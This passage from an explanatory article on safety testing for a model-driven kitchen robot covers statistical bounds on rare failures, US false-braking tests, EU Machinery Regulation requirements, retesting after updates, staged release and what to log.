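Even with such savings, it isn't practical to demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in 10,000. The real failure rate can be no higher than the simulated failure rate plus the rate at which the real robot fails where the simulated one doesn't. Only real trials can put an upper bound on that second rate. If 60 pairs of real and simulated runs contain no such case, the rule of three still allows a rate of up to 5%, however many simulated runs the maker adds. Simulation is more useful for finding failures, because the maker can take a scene where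 the simulated robot fails and recreate it on a real counter with cold water.

Splitting a rare failure into steps can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Betschinske and colleagues describe estimating the probability of each step in a causal chain separately, then multiplying the probabilities. Suppose the robot pours into a missing mug only if the camera check and the weighing pad both fail. If the check fails in at most 1% of cases, and the pad fails in at most 1% of the cases where the check has failed, then both fail in at most 1 in 10,000 cases. Establishing each 1% limit with 97.5% confidence takes about 370 trials with no failures, which gives at least 95% confidence that both limits hold.

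The second part is difficult because the tester needs 370 situations in which the check has already failed. The tester can create these with phantoms such as printed tea towels, but they may not resemble the failures that will happen in homes. Betschinske and colleagues rate this and other ways to reduce testing, and conclude that none can fully replace driving on real roads.

### A numerical test for false braking

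US law includes a false-activation test. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* describes two scenes in which a car has no reason to brake. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h towards a 2.4 by 3.7 metre steel plate, 25 millimetres thick, of the kind used to cover trenches at roadworks. In the other, it drives at the same speed between two stationary vehicles 4.5 metres apart.

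Both tests take place in daylight, with and without the driver braking. The automatic system must add less than 0.25 g, or about 2.5 m/s², to the peak deceleration from the driver's braking alone. The rule therefore allows a slight false reaction, and two testers with the same equipment should reach the same verdict. The rule also requires the car to avoid hitting other vehicles and dummy pedestrians, so a manufacturer can't pass by making the brakes insensitive.

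Manufacturers must comply with the automatic emergency braking mandate from 1 September 2029. NHTSA's press release of 24 November 2026, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, announces a proposal to move that date to 1 September 2031, and the date for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The extension is not yet final, although the title suggests it is. The agency is asking for comments and for data on false braking.

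The test sets no maximum rate of false braking per kilometre, and a car that brakes for one steel plate in 100 would usually pass a handful of runs. It also excludes rain, overhead structures and driving towards a low sun, although many owners in NHTSA's Tesla investigation mentioned sunshine and shadows.

A robot maker could still copy the format. The kitchen limits in this table are invented.

| | Car | Kitchen robot |
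|---|---|---|
| Harmless thing that may look real | Steel plate on the road | Mug printed on a tea towel |
| Gap with enough room | Between two stationary vehicles | Between two bottles |
| Speed | 80 km/h | Normal working speed |
| Limit on the false reaction | Less than 0.25 g of added deceleration | Kettle tilts less than 5 degrees, and the arm stays within 2 cm of its path |
| Matching test with something real | Avoid a dummy pedestrian | Pour into a real mug, and stop for a dummy hand |

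### What European law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. A British government memorandum written after the latest amendment gives the same date. The memorandum is included in *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy.

The regulation requires the manufacturer to assess the risks and address them in a fixed order, but it sets no tolerable number of false actions. The manufacturer must first eliminate hazards where possible, then add protective measures, and only then warn users about the remaining risks. A label saying "check that the mug is there" therefore can't replace an interlock that the manufacturer could have fitted.

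Its strictest procedure covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. An independent body must always assess them, whether the manufacturer sells them separately or builds them into a machine. For control systems with self-evolving behaviour that work with some autonomy, the regulation also requires that

- the machine never acts beyond its defined task and movement space,
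- software-based safety systems can record data about their safety decisions, and the manufacturer keeps the data for a year,
- people can correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

It is unclear how much of this applies to a VLA. A model that only chooses how to fetch butter performs no safety function if separate hardware limits its force and speed. An existence check that the maker relies on to prevent scalds probably does perform one. But a network whose weights stay fixed after sale doesn't evolve in the ordinary sense. Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* uses a broader reading, under which even a pre-trained model may count as self-evolving if it adapts during operation. Intertek sells certification, so it has an interest in the broader reading. A maker would benefit from settling the question with an assessment body before building the robot.

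The regulation might not cover the kitchen robot at all, because it excludes many household appliances that fall under other EU rules on electrical or radio equipment. The exclusion is much less likely to apply to the same arm in a restaurant kitchen.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved most rules for high-risk AI in machinery out of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028, according to the amendment reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. Until then, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation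 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the existing safety requirements apply in full for now, but that much depends on what the Commission writes.

### Testing again after an update

After a policy is retrained, its count of trials without a failure restarts at zero, because the rule of three treats it as a new system. Retraining may improve a policy on average but break behaviours that were sound before, as happened with the repair for state hallucination.

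The legal definition of a "substantial modification" is looser than the statistical one. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change counts only if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it calls for new protective measures. A planned monthly model update might not meet this definition, but it could still make the robot reach for mugs that aren't there.

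The maker doesn't have to repeat everything. Which tests to repeat depends on what has changed.

| Change | What to test again | Evidence that usually still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained policy | Removal, renaming and displacement, valid commands, and the monitor with a newly calibrated conformal threshold | Tests of the weighing pad and force limit |
| New planner or prompt | Invented objects in its steps, and false refusals | Tests of the policy with steps written by hand |
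| New detector or threshold | Missed and invented objects, false refusals, and the errors it shares with the monitor | Tests of the policy without the check |
| Moved camera | Nearly everything that uses images | Tests of the grip and force sensors |

A simple first test is to run the new model, with the motors off, on images recorded during earlier failures. The maker can reject the model if its planned motion still ends at the absent butter. Betschinske and colleagues warn that recordings from an older system can bias an estimate unless the maker shows that they are equivalent to new ones, so recordings are better for rejecting a model than for approving one.

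At 200 trials a day, 30,000 trials take five months, so a maker who updates the model every month can never finish testing one version before the next replaces it. This is a strong reason to let parts that rarely change, such as the weighing pad, control the most dangerous actions.

### Releasing the robot in stages

A maker can start with the motors off and record what the robot would have done. This is safe and quick, but it shows only the start of each motion, because the arm never changes the scene. Next, the arm can move slowly in a test kitchen with nobody in reach, and after that in a few homes, where it fetches only light, unbreakable things. For each stage, the maker should decide in advance which results would allow the next stage and which would end the trial.

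A fleet of a hundred kitchen robots would collect evidence quickly, receiving 2,000 commands to act on absent objects each day and 30,000 in about two weeks. But the maker would learn of each failure only after it happened in someone's home, so these early robots should do only tasks in which a mistake is harmless.

The maker can test pouring safely with cold water, but cold water makes no steam, and steam is one of the triggering conditions in the hazard list. A perfect record with cold water is therefore weak evidence that the robot can pour safely from a boiling kettle. The maker would have to test hot pouring separately, behind a screen.

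ISO 21448 requires monitoring in the field after release, including checking whether the original estimate of the remaining risk was right. If the figure of 73 false reaches a year per robot is correct, 100 robots should make about 20 a day. If the errors are independent, a day with 40 would almost never happen by chance, so after such a day the maker should restrict the robots until someone finds the cause.

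### What to log

This monitoring works only if someone can recognise a false reach afterwards. Ståhl and Romani describe an imaginary forklift whose automatic brake fails to detect a person, and which keeps no record that could show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Besides the images, commands and gripper readings needed to reconstruct a false reach, a VLA's log should contain

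- the planner's steps,
- the scores and thresholds of the existence check and the monitor,
- the version of every model and safety program,
- the random numbers behind each motion, so that engineers can compute the same motion again,
- every refusal, with the image that led to it.

None of this proves that the mug was missing. If the robot misidentified a printed mug as a real one, its camera image may mislead a reviewer too. The robot can take another picture from a different angle after the arm withdraws, and record the weight on the pad. It can also ask the owner whether the object was there, though not after every command.

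A maker who saves only the rollouts that set off an alarm will never see the failures that every check missed. Reviewing a random 1% of all rollouts would find some of them, but slowly. If each robot makes 73 false reaches a year, the sample would include one about every 500 days for a single robot, or about every five days for a fleet of 100. Saving every rollout in which the gripper closes completely would find most empty grasps much sooner, but it would miss a pour into a missing mug, because the kettle keeps the gripper from closing completely.

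The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to keep a record of safety software versions for five years after each upload, but data on safety decisions for only one year. A manufacturer that wants to compare this year's model with one from two years ago has to keep the decision data longer than the regulation requires. For a home robot, this means storing pictures of a family's kitchen, so it makes sense to save short clips and blur the faces.
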